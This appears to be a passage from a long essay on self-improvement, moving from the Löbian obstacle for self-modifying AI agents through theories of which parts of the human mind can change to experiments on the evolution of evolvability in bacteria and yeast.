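According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement. If T could prove the general step, it could therefore prove every statement, including that it is safe to open all the gates during a flood. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this "Löbian obstacle" for agents that build similar agents, which in turn build others. The program could approve a version with a weaker proof system that T can prove sound. But that version would need an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove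 less.

*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers adding an axiom that lets an agent trust future versions of itself that use the same proof system. Löb's theorem shows that this axiom, though it looks reasonable, is too powerful. The paper does find that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, an agent can justify minor changes that leave most of its design intact. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. For a self-modifying program, that could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, which works by reintroducing a protected level that it cannot change.

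The obstacle also seems to affect real machines, which have limited memory and time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources. Giving up certainty looks like a more promising way around the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it will do in every situation it might face. Any plan that involves rewriting itself has a counterpart that produces the same outward behavior without the rewriting. If only behavior affects utility, the agent has no reason to prefer the rewriting plan.

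Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", since no real agent could plan everything in advance. An agent that decides one situation at a time can fall into traps. In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and might then have reason to rewrite itself. Their theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such traps don't occur. Both theorems show why an agent would leave itself unchanged, rather than how it could improve. A plan in this model lists actions but not the time spent thinking, so the model can't represent a faster way to reach the same decisions.

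*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The results on trust seem to support this weaker requirement. They show that it is very hard for a system to be certain that its successor will reason correctly, but a system that accepts some risk of error can still change itself, as evolution and people do.

### No free lunch

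In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems for optimization. All search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem on a finite set of candidates, if we count only how many different candidates each method has examined.

If three boxes may each contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher allowed to open two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight, whichever two it opens, even if it uses the contents of the first box to choose the second. A searcher that rewrites its own code gains nothing on average across the eight arrangements, because rewriting is just a complicated way of deciding which box to open.

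Suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighboring boxes. Only two arrangements are left, and the middle box has a coin in both. A searcher that works this out over several rounds will then find a coin in the first box it opens every time, while one that keeps starting at the left end will do so only half the time. So the theorems rule out a method that is better on *every* collection of problems, but not one that gets better at problems with something in common. The simulated regulatory links in the previous section helped for this reason. The theorems also don't rule out a rewrite that examines the same candidates in less time.

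It is therefore an empirical question how much exploitable structure there is in the problem of designing a better mind. Baum told Yudkowsky that writing the software of intelligence is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method avoids enormous searches as the problem grows. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of *optimal* intelligence. But he argued that successive improvements can't be that hard to find, because natural selection found a long series of them on the way to humans without needing exponentially more generations for each. This is some evidence that the early steps are manageable, although nobody has a scale for measuring them. Yudkowsky also accepted that a self-improving program might run into much harder problems later.

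### Whether some level must stay fixed

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that beneath anything that seems to change its own rules is a level it does not change, which he called the inviolate level. In passages collected in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, he grants that people change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules. But their neurons still run in the same way, and "You can't 'think' your neurons into running some nonneural way". He compares the mind to M. C. Escher's print of two hands that draw each other, which looks like a closed loop even though Escher drew both hands. His example from computing is a program in the language LISP that alters its own structure. One level down, the only program running is the LISP interpreter, which never changes, and the alterations are changes to its data.

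Hofstadter also uses the bottom level to answer a regress about rules. If a machine needed a further rule to apply each rule, it could never start. It can start because its lowest-level rules are built into hardware, which runs by the laws of physics and needs no further rule. A regress in which each improver needs another to improve it can also end at the hardware, which runs a program that edits itself.

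Yudkowsky's position is compatible with this. He challenged Baum to think his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, so he agreed that the brain has a level its owner can't change by thinking. He argued in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that fixed machine code and physics would do none of the optimizing, whereas the brain's fixed level does a great deal of it.

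One can test this by replacing the fixed level and seeing whether the search changes. A chess program moved to a different make of processor will choose the same moves if it searches to the same depth. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough memory, so the choice of processor affects how fast a program's search methods run but doesn't limit which ones it can adopt. But if the rules by which neurons strengthen their connections were different, a person would learn different things from the same experience. Likewise, if Baum's auctioneer picked the lowest bid instead of the highest, different programs would win and the system would learn something else.

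So Hofstadter is right that something always stays fixed but, as Yudkowsky argues, it need not be the part that does the searching. The Gödel machine complicates this a little because all of its software is open to change. Its initial axioms and utility function still determine which changes it makes, and it can adopt a new utility function only if the change is acceptable under the old one. Its starting criterion can therefore keep shaping the search without being protected from change.

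### What evolution can and cannot edit

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, lists three requirements for evolution: entities that copy themselves, variation among them, and selection. On this account, companies do not evolve, even though they vary and bad ones go bankrupt, because a new company founded by a successful one may be nothing like its parent.

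In living things, genes affect copying and variation, as modifier alleles show. They also affect population structure, since a plant whose seeds drift farther will have different competitors and mates. Mutations in these genes can alter all three.

A mutation cannot rewrite differential reproduction, however, because no gene contains an instruction for it. If ten fast deer leave two surviving offspring each and ten slow deer leave one each, and the offspring resemble their parents, then two-thirds of the next generation will be fast. In a computer simulation of evolution, "keep the fitter half" may be a line of code, and a programmer could let the simulated organisms change it. Real organisms can affect how strong selection is, for example by caring for young that would otherwise die, but whichever types leave more descendants still become more common.

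Yudkowsky's "protected interpreter" is therefore only partly right as a description of evolution. No gene can change differential reproduction, which, unlike machine code, does some of the optimizing by determining which variants last. But the genome encodes the part of the search that produces the variants, so mutation and selection can change that part.

### Optimizers that build other optimizers

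Evolution has also built new optimizers. *Evolutions Building Evolutions*, an essay on nested searches, describes each search as a generator that produces possible responses and a test that filters them. Some plants infested with caterpillars release a chemical that attracts the caterpillars' predators. Mutation produced this response and natural selection tested it over many generations. A pigeon that gets food when it pecks a lever soon pecks it more often. Here the generator is the bird's range of possible actions and the test is its reward system. Natural selection built both but plays no part in the learning itself.

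The inner search is faster largely because it gets better feedback. Branwen's essay compares evolution to running a business and learning only whether it has gone bankrupt. That single bit is the only feedback on perhaps billions of decisions. A learning brain can find out within seconds whether a particular action worked. But the brain's test is only a proxy for reproduction. A pigeon's reward system makes it seek food, which usually helps it breed, but also leads it to eat poisoned grain.

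Evolution did not improve itself by producing the pigeon brain, because what the bird learns doesn't change how pigeon genes mutate or recombine. The search for better pigeon genes is about as slow as before. Yudkowsky called object-level feedback with a roughly constant improver a "weakly self-improving process", and he put the evolution of human ancestors in this category. In a strongly self-improving process, better products also make the improver more intelligent.

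The distinction depends on whether the new optimizer takes over any of the old one's work. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats agents as parts of the world they act on, finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. On that view, a program that writes a better program and hands its job over has improved itself, even if its own code is unchanged. Brains have taken over a little of evolution's job. A pigeon breeder who decides which birds mate does some of the selecting and can change a breed far faster than natural selection would, though he may select for a fan-shaped tail that would soon get the bird killed in the wild.

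## Theory: which parts of a mind its owner can change

As Yudkowsky told Baum, people cannot make their neurons run faster by thinking. But they might improve in other ways, by learning a better method, noticing their mistakes sooner or buying a notebook. People disagree about which of these change the mind and which only give it something new to work with.

### Three descriptions of one sum

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to separate these cases. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) argues that fully understanding any device that processes information requires describing its task (what it computes and why), its algorithm (the steps it follows and the notation those steps work on), and its physical machinery. In Marr's example, the task of a supermarket cash register is addition, because shoppers expect the same total in whatever order they present their goods. Its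 algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm using very different machinery.

A shopper adds 498 and 367 in her head by carrying digits, as she learned at school. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and continues until she gets 865. A friend then shows her a shortcut, which is to add 500 to 367 and subtract 2. She now has a new algorithm for the same task, but her neurons still fire and adjust their connections by the same rules. Coffee would do roughly the opposite, acting on her neurons while she kept carrying digits. If she decided that "less than 900" was a good enough answer, she would be changing the task.

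Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. If the shopper forgets a carry, she will get 765 or 855. If she uses the shortcut and forgets to take off the 2, she will get 867. A psychologist can therefore often work out which method someone uses from their mistakes alone.

*Marr's three levels*, a re-evaluation in the journal *Minds and Machines*, objects that the word "level" mixes up how finely we describe a system with what role a part plays in a larger whole. The same problem arises with the sum. For someone who is carrying digits, "8 and 7 make 15" is a single basic step, but she might produce it by counting on her fingers or by remembering it. If she memorizes the addition table, she has replaced part of the machinery that her carrying relies on, without changing how her neurons work. So the claim that people can't change the machinery of their thinking is much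 safer for neurons than for the many processes between neurons and deliberate methods.

### What knowledge does not change

Vision is one of those processes, and there is a strong case that it is a closed system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that the mind contains modules, specialized systems that run automatically on one kind of input and can't draw on what the person knows. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn similarly called the early stages of vision cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs and desires cannot alter how they work. Illusions are the familiar evidence. Two rectangles printed in the same gray can look different if their surroundings differ, and someone who measures the ink and understands the effect will still see one as lighter.

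Many psychologists think that desires, moods and beliefs change what people see. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, and argued that none gives compelling evidence. They excluded cases in which a person only changes the input to her visual system, such as closing her eyes to see darkness, because this doesn't change how the system processes light.

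Firestone and Scholl based one test on an old mistake about the painter El Greco. People once suggested that he painted elongated figures because astigmatism made the world look stretched to him, but his canvas would have looked stretched too, cancelling out the distortion. In one of the disputed experiments, volunteers who had recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated it with a scale of gray patches. If the volunteers really saw a darker world, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have vanished. It didn't, so recalling the act must have affected their judgments rather than their vision.

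Critics can also point to the nerve pathways that run from "higher" brain regions back down to visual ones. Firestone and Scholl reply that most brain regions do several jobs. Parts of the visual cortex also take part in imagery and recall, so a descending pathway need not carry beliefs into the process of seeing. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the wiring leaves the question open. The El Greco test is also limited, because it works only when a distortion should affect the scale as much as the thing being rated. Their case is strong against the experiments they re-ran but weaker against the rest of the 175.

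Even if they are entirely right, vision can change through experience. People tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as an object rather than as background. The tendency disappears when the outline is upside down, even if people know what it is. Past viewing has made the visual system more sensitive to certain contours, but knowing what the shape is makes no difference. A person therefore can't change how she sees by deciding to, but she may be able to change it slowly by choosing what to look at. We can also infer little from impenetrability about deliberate reasoning, which Fodor did not regard as modular.

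### Where effort can act

The psychologist Keith Stanovich divides the mind into three parts, which gives a more definite account of where deliberate effort might help. Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe this division in a defense of dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower thinking that uses working memory (the small store that holds information while we work on it). The autonomous mind produces the automatic responses. The algorithmic mind can suppress a response and keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. The reflective mind contains goals and habits of thought, such as a tendency to look for other points of view, and it determines whether the algorithmic mind begins to suppress a response at all. In *Rationality and the reflective mind*, Stanovich describes the reflective mind's key function as detecting when automatic processing needs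 interrupting.

In experiments that Evans and Stanovich describe, 71 percent of responses accepted this argument as valid: no addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. It is invalid because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form with the absurd conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. To get the cigarette argument right, a person has to set aside her knowledge that the conclusion is true and imagine a world in which cigarettes are the only addictive things. She may fail because she can't keep that world in mind, which is a limit of the algorithmic mind, or because she never thinks to check, which is a failure of the reflective mind.

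The second failure looks easier to fix. People can learn the rule "check whether the conclusion follows even when you agree with it" in a minute, whereas no instruction enlarges working memory. The autonomous mind can also change, because well-practiced skills become automatic. Automatic thinking doesn't always need fixing, since it often gives the right answer where familiar cues are reliable, and slow reasoning can introduce its own errors. Automatic thinking does badly where the cues mislead, for example in a supermarket laid out to make people spend more.

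The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the supposed features of the two kinds of thinking, such as speed and lack of awareness, don't reliably occur together. Evans and Stanovich reply that most of those features are only correlates, and that the theory needs just one defining difference. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that a conflict between two rules could explain the results on believable arguments without two types of process. In response, Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which volunteers are hurried or have to hold other information in memory. The volunteers' logical accuracy falls, and they rely more on whether they believe the conclusion. If the extra burden only made the task harder, they should guess more at random, and belief should matter less.

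This is decent evidence for two types of processing. The further division between algorithmic and reflective minds rests largely on differences between people, since intelligence tests and questionnaires about thinking habits measure different things. But a habit that differs between people isn't necessarily one that a person can change. And someone who learns a rule, such as Bayes's theorem, won't necessarily use it.

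### Mechanisms that culture built

So far, we have treated the mind as having a fixed set of mechanisms, which a person can use well or badly. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that culture supplies some of the mind's mechanisms as well as the beliefs and techniques they process. She calls these mechanisms "cognitive gadgets". Reading is the clearest example. Literate adults have specialized mechanisms for turning marks into speech, but writing is only about 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved for the purpose. Children who are taught to read build these mechanisms from general abilities to see, learn and remember.

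Heyes thinks imitation may have a similar origin. Babies can't see their own faces, so to copy a smile they have to link the sight of a smile to the movements that produce one. On Heyes's account, they learn these links through mirrors, shared activities and adults who copy them. A large study found no sign that newborns imitate any of 11 gestures. Imitation is also narrow, as one would expect if it relies on learned links. People who watch someone press a sequence of keys can reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs.

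Her other main example is mindreading, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or wants. The first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language learned it when it had very few signs for mental states. Although they were ten years older than people who learned the language later, when it had more such signs, they were less likely to pass a test of whether they understood that someone could hold a false belief. If people learned mindreading by examining their own minds, the extra ten years should have helped. The comparison suggests that people learn it through conversation instead, though it is one natural experiment in an unusual community.

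The psychologist Marco Del Giudice criticized Heyes's use of twin studies. She conceded that she had misreported one, which attributed 30 percent of the variation in imitation at age two to genes. But she replied that her case for imitation rests on training experiments, and that the genes might affect attention or motivation rather than imitation itself. Another objection comes from eye-movement studies, which suggest that apes and infants expect others to act on false beliefs without having learned to from conversation. Heyes answers that a different, simpler mechanism may guide those eye movements. If so, infants and adults pass their tests for different reasons, but her critics can still say that the adult mechanism develops from the early one. This dispute does not affect the case of reading.

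If Heyes is right even about reading, Yudkowsky's word "shallow" is doubtful, since culture has changed how people process information as well as what they know. But her account agrees with him on another point, because general learning mechanisms build the gadgets, and she finds no evidence that the most basic of these mechanisms, associative learning, changed in any major way during human evolution. She also says that human minds did not design the gadgets. Although people have planned literacy programs, nobody planned imitation, and most gadgets, on her account, spread because the people who had them passed them on to more learners. If so, most gadgets improved human thinking without anyone deliberately reshaping it.

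### The person and the notebook

Yudkowsky's claim about humans also assumes that we can tell a mind from its tools. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) deny that the skull is the obvious place to draw that line. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook of useful information. To get to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers where the museum is. They argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it should count as part of his mind. Under this parity principle, whether something is part of a mind depends on what it does in the person's thinking rather than where it is. If they are right, inventing a better notebook counts as improving a mind.

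One could object that a notebook is a tool. Otto has to find the page and read it, and his brain does the reading. The ink also means something only because people interpret it, which does not seem true of Inga's memories. A defender can answer that these are differences in how the information is stored, and that nobody would deny that a memory was part of Inga's mind because it was stored unusually. But the objector can reply that interpretation is what makes something a mind, which would exclude the notebook. The two sides disagree about what "mind" means, so more facts about Otto are unlikely to settle the dispute.

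The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two parts of the argument. One concerns processing, such as the work of a calculator that someone always carries and regularly uses. The other, which she considers more contentious, concerns beliefs, such as Otto's about the museum. Self-improvement depends more on processing. A calculator carries out steps that its user would otherwise do herself, so the two together use a different algorithm from the one she would use alone, whether or not the calculator counts as part of her mind.

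The American engineer Douglas Engelbart had already studied that combination in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), where he treated a trained person, together with language, artifacts and methods, as the thing to be improved. He expected a change in one of these to make changes in the others worthwhile. To show how much thought depends on tools, he considered a pencil tied to a brick, which makes writing so slow and tiring that people would write less and organize their work differently. A good word processor makes rearranging a draft easy, so a writer can start with scattered notes and find the order later, which is a new method as well as a faster one. Engelbart also wanted researchers to use each improved system to design the next.

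On this view, what improves is the combination of a person with her language, methods and artifacts, and Yudkowsky's division between humans and their external systems splits that combination. Language and methods begin outside a person, but training puts much of them in her head, while artifacts stay outside. It is reasonable to say both that the combination has improved its own way of working and that the brain's learning rules have stayed the same.

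### Telling the changes apart

Testing what a person can do after practice, and under what conditions, can help show what changed. Suppose the shopper practices mental addition for a month and doubles her speed. She may have memorized more sums, learned the shortcut, or enlarged her working memory. If she has memorized sums, she will improve most on the ones she practiced. The shortcut will also help with new sums if one number is close to a round one, which psychologists call near transfer. A larger working memory should also help her repeat a telephone number backwards or follow a complicated sentence, which is far transfer. Claims that training improves thinking in general need evidence of far transfer, preferably from several different tests, since a trick can raise any single score. They also need a comparison group that practices something else for the same time, because people do better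 on most tests the second time.

We should also ask whether the gain lasts. If the shopper is quicker only on days when she drinks coffee, the coffee has tuned her thinking for a few hours. If she is still quicker a year after her last practice session, she has kept something, but it may be only the shortcut, so we still need to test for transfer. A temporary gain can still be valuable if she can have it whenever she wants.

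The remaining test is to take the tool away. If she used a calculator for the month and is no faster without it than she was at the start, the improvement belonged to her and the calculator together. If she worked with pencil and paper and can now picture the columns in her head, she has learned to do part of the method without the paper. She may also be slower than before, because she let the calculator do what she used to practice. None of these results counts against Clark and Chalmers, since removing part of Inga's brain would harm her memory too. The test can't settle where a mind ends, but it does distinguish a person who has better tools from one who has learned something she can use without them.

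A brain scan cannot replace these tests, because all lasting learning changes the brain. A visible change after training may come from a memorized list, a new method or a larger working memory. Marr warned against inferring algorithms from findings about neurons, particularly before we know what information needs to be represented. Less activity on a scan could mean the shopper has become more efficient or has stopped trying. To show that the learning process itself had improved, researchers would have to give her something unrelated to learn, such as a new alphabet, and find that she learned more of it than similar people did with the same amount of practice.

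## Evolution experiments with bacteria and yeast

Microbiologists can thaw a lineage's frozen ancestor and test whether its descendants have become better at evolving as well as at growing. Testing whether a person has become better at learning is harder, because researchers need similar people to compare her with.

### Selecting lineages for how they mutate

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey describe a three-year experiment in which they made lineages of bacteria compete over how reliably they could mutate. The bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, takes two forms when it grows in an unshaken glass tube. One form overproduces cellulose, so its cells stick together in a mat at the surface. The other makes no cellulose and colonizes the mat. Each form creates conditions that favor the other. The mat gives non-producers somewhere to live, and non-producers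 use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favors cells that can reach the surface.

The researchers started each lineage from a single mat-forming type. After six days they spread a sample on an agar plate, where the two forms grow into colonies that look different. If they saw a colony of non-producers, they used it to start a fresh tube, and three days later they looked for mat-formers again. Since each tube began with only one form, the other had to arise by a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the other form, the researchers counted it as extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

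The experiment used four metapopulations, each a group of eight lineages. Selection favored the fastest-growing cells within each tube and, among tubes, the lineages that could mutate into the next form on time.

In two of the groups, a lineage that had lost a DNA repair gene took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. A third group died out at the 48th transition between forms, when none of its lineages could produce the required form. In the fourth, a single lineage also took over. One short stretch of its DNA, in a gene that helps control cellulose production, mutated about 10,000 times faster than in its ancestor, while its general mutation rate was unchanged.

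### How the fast-mutating sequence works

The gene's original sequence includes GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands sometimes separate and rejoin out of line, so that one GGTG pairs with the partner of the other. The cell then copies the letters in between a second time. This error, called slipped-strand mispairing, leaves the gene with an extra GGTGCCC.

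Cells read a gene three letters at a time. Seven extra letters shift every later group of three, so the cell can no longer make a working protein. That protein normally breaks down a signaling molecule that switches on cellulose production. Without the protein, the molecule builds up and the cell becomes a mat-former.

A second slip can reverse the change. If the gene loses the extra copy, it returns to its original sequence. It also works again if it gains two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Each additional copy gives the strands more places to misalign. With one extra copy, the gene's rate of frame-shifting mutations was about 450 times the ancestral rate, and with five it was more than 10,000 times. As lineages came to rely on this switch, the extinction rate fell from 26 to 10 percent per transition.

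No step toward the switch depended on its future usefulness, because each mutation spread by producing the form needed at the time. At first, lineages changed form through mutations in many different genes, and often reached a dead end by breaking something that no likely mutation could repair. Later the changes concentrated on one regulatory gene. Some mutations weakened its protein, which produced mat-formers. Others compensated by making the cell transcribe the gene more often, which turned mat-formers back into non-producers. After 24 such mutations, the cell was transcribing the gene 30 times as much as its ancestor did. Transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation, and slips in the gene had become three times as common before it gained its first lasting repeat.

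Barnett and colleagues then started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, cut the population size to a thirtieth, and allowed only 24 hours for each transition. Most lineages made the first transition by losing the extra copy, and all of those died out at the next one. The lineages that survived had gained copies instead. After ten transitions they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. The switch could therefore adapt to a faster pace of change.

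It also had a side benefit, because a lineage that changes form early in the six-day period has time left for other useful mutations to spread. When the repeat caused a transition from mat-former to non-producer, an additional mutation came with it 21 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for other transitions of this kind. Fitness tests on a sample of these extra mutations showed that at least some were beneficial.

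In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), Paul Rainey, the study's senior author, says that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". It appears that way because the lineage had already faced the same two demands in alternation dozens of times. Apart from saving time, the switch prepares the lineage only for those two demands. Only one group in four evolved the switch, and the bacteria that founded the groups already carried about nine mutations each from an earlier experiment of the same kind.

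### Where nature imposes the same test

The experimenters also created the selection among lineages by allowing survivors to replace failed lineages. Without this replacement, all four groups would have died out early. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and expect such strict conditions to be uncommon in nature. Their main exception is disease, where an immune system destroys the variants it recognizes and bottlenecks leave few survivors, which must then produce new variants.

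Disease-causing bacteria have sequences like the one that evolved in the laboratory, called contingency loci. These are genes containing short repeats that slip easily, and their products usually affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings. Their existence had long suggested that selection can concentrate mutation where it is useful, but nobody can observe how a natural one evolved. The *Pseudomonas* experiment shows one way such a locus can arise.

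The immune system learns to attack a surface protein of the Lyme disease bacterium, *Borrelia burgdorferi*. The bacterium keeps changing this protein by copying pieces of spare gene segments, called cassettes, into the protein's active gene. It never expresses the cassettes directly. In infected mice, new versions of the protein replace nearly all the old ones within two to four weeks. The more the cassettes differ from one another, the more new versions the bacterium can make.

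*Natural Selection Promotes Antigenic Evolvability* (Graves, Ros and colleagues, 2013) examines whether selection favored this variety. Some changes to a gene's letters alter the protein it encodes, while others are silent. If selection had not acted on the cassettes, the two kinds should be about equally common, after allowing for how many changes of each kind are possible. In the regions encoding parts of the protein that the immune system can detect, protein-altering differences were more common in all 12 strains examined, and the excess was statistically significant in ten. The cell doesn't express the cassettes, so variety among them doesn't benefit it until a piece enters the active gene. This makes the variety hard to explain as a by-product of some other function.

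This is good evidence, and one of the paper's coauthors is Paul Sniegowski, who had earlier objected that selection lacks foresight. But the conclusion is inferred from present-day sequences, since nobody had competed strains that differed only in the variety of their cassettes. Graves and colleagues also can't tell whether selection favored whole infections that kept changing or individual cells whose offspring differed from one another. They expect clear cases only in genes that stay closely linked to the variants they produce. Dustin Brisson, the senior author, says in *Evolution can select for evolvability, biologists find* (2013) that it would be "incredibly difficult" to demonstrate the same thing in free-living organisms such as humans.

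### Mutators in the long-term *E. coli* experiment

In 1988, Richard Lenski began an experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. They have grown in the same sugar-limited medium for more than 73,000 generations without recombination, and nobody replaces failing lineages. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) traces how the mutation rates changed, using DNA samples taken over 60,000 generations.

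Six of the twelve populations became mutators. In some, a damaged repair gene appeared within the first 3,000 generations, and in another, one appeared only after more than 34,000. The damaged genes probably spread along with highly beneficial mutations in the same genomes, as theory predicts for large asexual populations adapting to new conditions.

The rate of new mutations later fell in three of the six. Couce and Tenaillon (2019), in *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions*, explain why this might happen. According to a classic rule, recurring harmful mutations reduce a population's fitness by roughly the rate at which they arise. An ordinary *E. coli* cell produces about two harmful mutations per 10,000 divisions, so the loss is about 0.02 percent. A mutator with 300 times the normal mutation rate produces about 600, so the loss is about 6 percent. A mutator lineage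 can more than offset this loss while mutations with large benefits are still available, but in a well-adapted population, an allele that restores the old rate should spread once it arises. In Couce and Tenaillon's simulations, such an allele spread more slowly when each harmful mutation was mild.

In one population, the restoring mutation could occur easily. A repair gene in the ancestor contains the six letters TGGCGC three times in a row. Slippage added a fourth copy, which disabled the repair. A later slip removed the extra copy and brought mutation rates back to about their original level. The same kind of slippage occurred in *Pseudomonas*, but here it affected a repair gene, so it raised and then lowered the mutation rate of the whole genome.

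A fall in the mutation rate does not necessarily mean that selection acted against mutation. Turrientes, Baquero and colleagues (2013), in *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*, took a mutator strain from a hospital patient's urine and grew it for about 1,500 generations. Cells with near-normal mutation rates appeared, although they still had the broken repair gene. The researchers suspect that these cells spread because they coped better with oxygen-rich conditions, partly by protecting themselves from reactive oxygen compounds. Because these compounds damage DNA, that protection would have lowered the mutation rate as a side effect. The researchers haven't proved this explanation.

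Mutators may matter most when a population is close to dying out. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, researchers grew 20 lines of *E. coli* in gradually increasing concentrations of alcohol for about two years. Eight lines came to tolerate 7 percent or more, which the paper attributes to raised mutation rates. The other twelve kept dying out and never got beyond 6 percent.

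Lenski's populations have also produced evidence about evolvability in a broader sense. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four strains from a frozen sample of one population, knowing from later samples which strains' mutations would take over and which would disappear. The two eventual winners were significantly less fit at that point than the two eventual losers. The researchers restarted evolution many times from each strain and concluded that the winners had prevailed because they had more room to improve. Nobody had imposed selection among lineages. A lineage only had to survive long enough for its potential to matter, as Ferrare and Good's model requires. However, this is one episode in one population, and the researchers chose it knowing how it ended.

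### Adding recombination

These *E. coli* populations reproduce without sex, so useful mutations in different cells have to compete. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested what happens when they can combine. He gave some *E. coli* a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that transfers pieces of the main chromosome from cell to cell. The controls had the same plasmid without a gene that it needs for transfer. Half of each group also lacked a repair gene, which raised their mutation rate about 30-fold. After 1,000 generations, the average gains in fitness were:

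| | Normal mutation rate | High mutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without recombination | 29% | 32% |
| With recombination | 32% | 43% |

With recombination, a 30-fold increase in the mutation rate added about eleven percentage points. It added only about three without recombination, because most of the extra useful mutations competed with one another. The benefit of changing a setting such as the mutation rate can therefore depend heavily on the search method.

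Cooper tested this explanation by following mutations in a single gene. In four populations with recombination, the mutations took an average of 300 generations to take over after they were detected. In two populations without it, they took 900. There, cells with the mutation were at first 3 to 5 percent fitter than their rivals but later lost this advantage entirely, because the rivals had acquired useful mutations of their own. Six populations is a small sample, but the pattern fits the explanation that recombination reduces competition between useful mutations.

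Recombination can also separate a useful mutation from harmful ones in the same genome. In *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, Gray and Goddard (2012) compared yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex, over 300 generations and 11 rounds of mating. They attributed the advantage of sex to this second mechanism. The two explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably depends on the population and its environment. Sex also helps when a population starts with plenty of genetic variation. In such yeast experiments, according to the review *Embracing Complexity*, existing variants respond to selection before new mutations do, and sex makes the process more efficient.

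However, a population that benefits from sex may not keep it. Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, and *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes* describes an attempt to make it mate regularly while it adapted to several kinds of stress. In about half the populations, apparent "cheaters" that got through the procedure without mating became dominant. This happened more often where selection was more intense. One possible reason is that a highly beneficial mutation can make the whole genome it arose in common, including the tendency to cheat, before other lineages can compete.

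### Mutations that make later mutations better

Evolvability can depend on the effects of mutations as well as on how often they occur and how they combine. A mutation's effect varies with the genome it occurs in. In *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, Wagner (2023) searched for mutations that improve the effects of later ones. He used two datasets from earlier researchers, who had made thousands of variants of a single molecule for each dataset and measured how fast cells grew with each variant.

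Let *w* be the fitness of a variant, and let *w̄* be the average fitness of the variants one mutation away from it. A beneficial mutation that turns the original type into a mutant counts as evolvability-enhancing if

*w̄*(around the mutant) − *w*(mutant) > *w̄*(around the original) − *w*(original)

Suppose the original has a fitness of 0.50 and its neighbors average 0.30, so the next mutation lowers fitness by 0.20 on average. A mutation raises fitness to 0.60, and the new neighbors average 0.58. The next mutation now lowers fitness by only 0.02 on average, so the first mutation qualifies. The comparison subtracts each type's own fitness because otherwise any beneficial mutation could qualify just by raising its neighbors' fitness along with its own.

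One set of measurements covered 7,882 variants of a bacterial protein that neutralizes a toxin. The variants differed at three positions in the protein. Among the mutations, 0.39 percent qualified, and they raised the average share of beneficial next mutations from about 21 to 36 percent. The other set covered 4,176 variants of a yeast RNA molecule. In the RNA, 5.7 percent of mutations qualified, and the share rose from about 34 to 51 percent. When Wagner shuffled the fitness values at random, qualifying mutations became about 300 times rarer in the protein and three times rarer in the RNA, so they reflect real structure in the landscapes. The strongest ones in the RNA stabilized its folded shape, and a more stable molecule can probably tolerate more changes.

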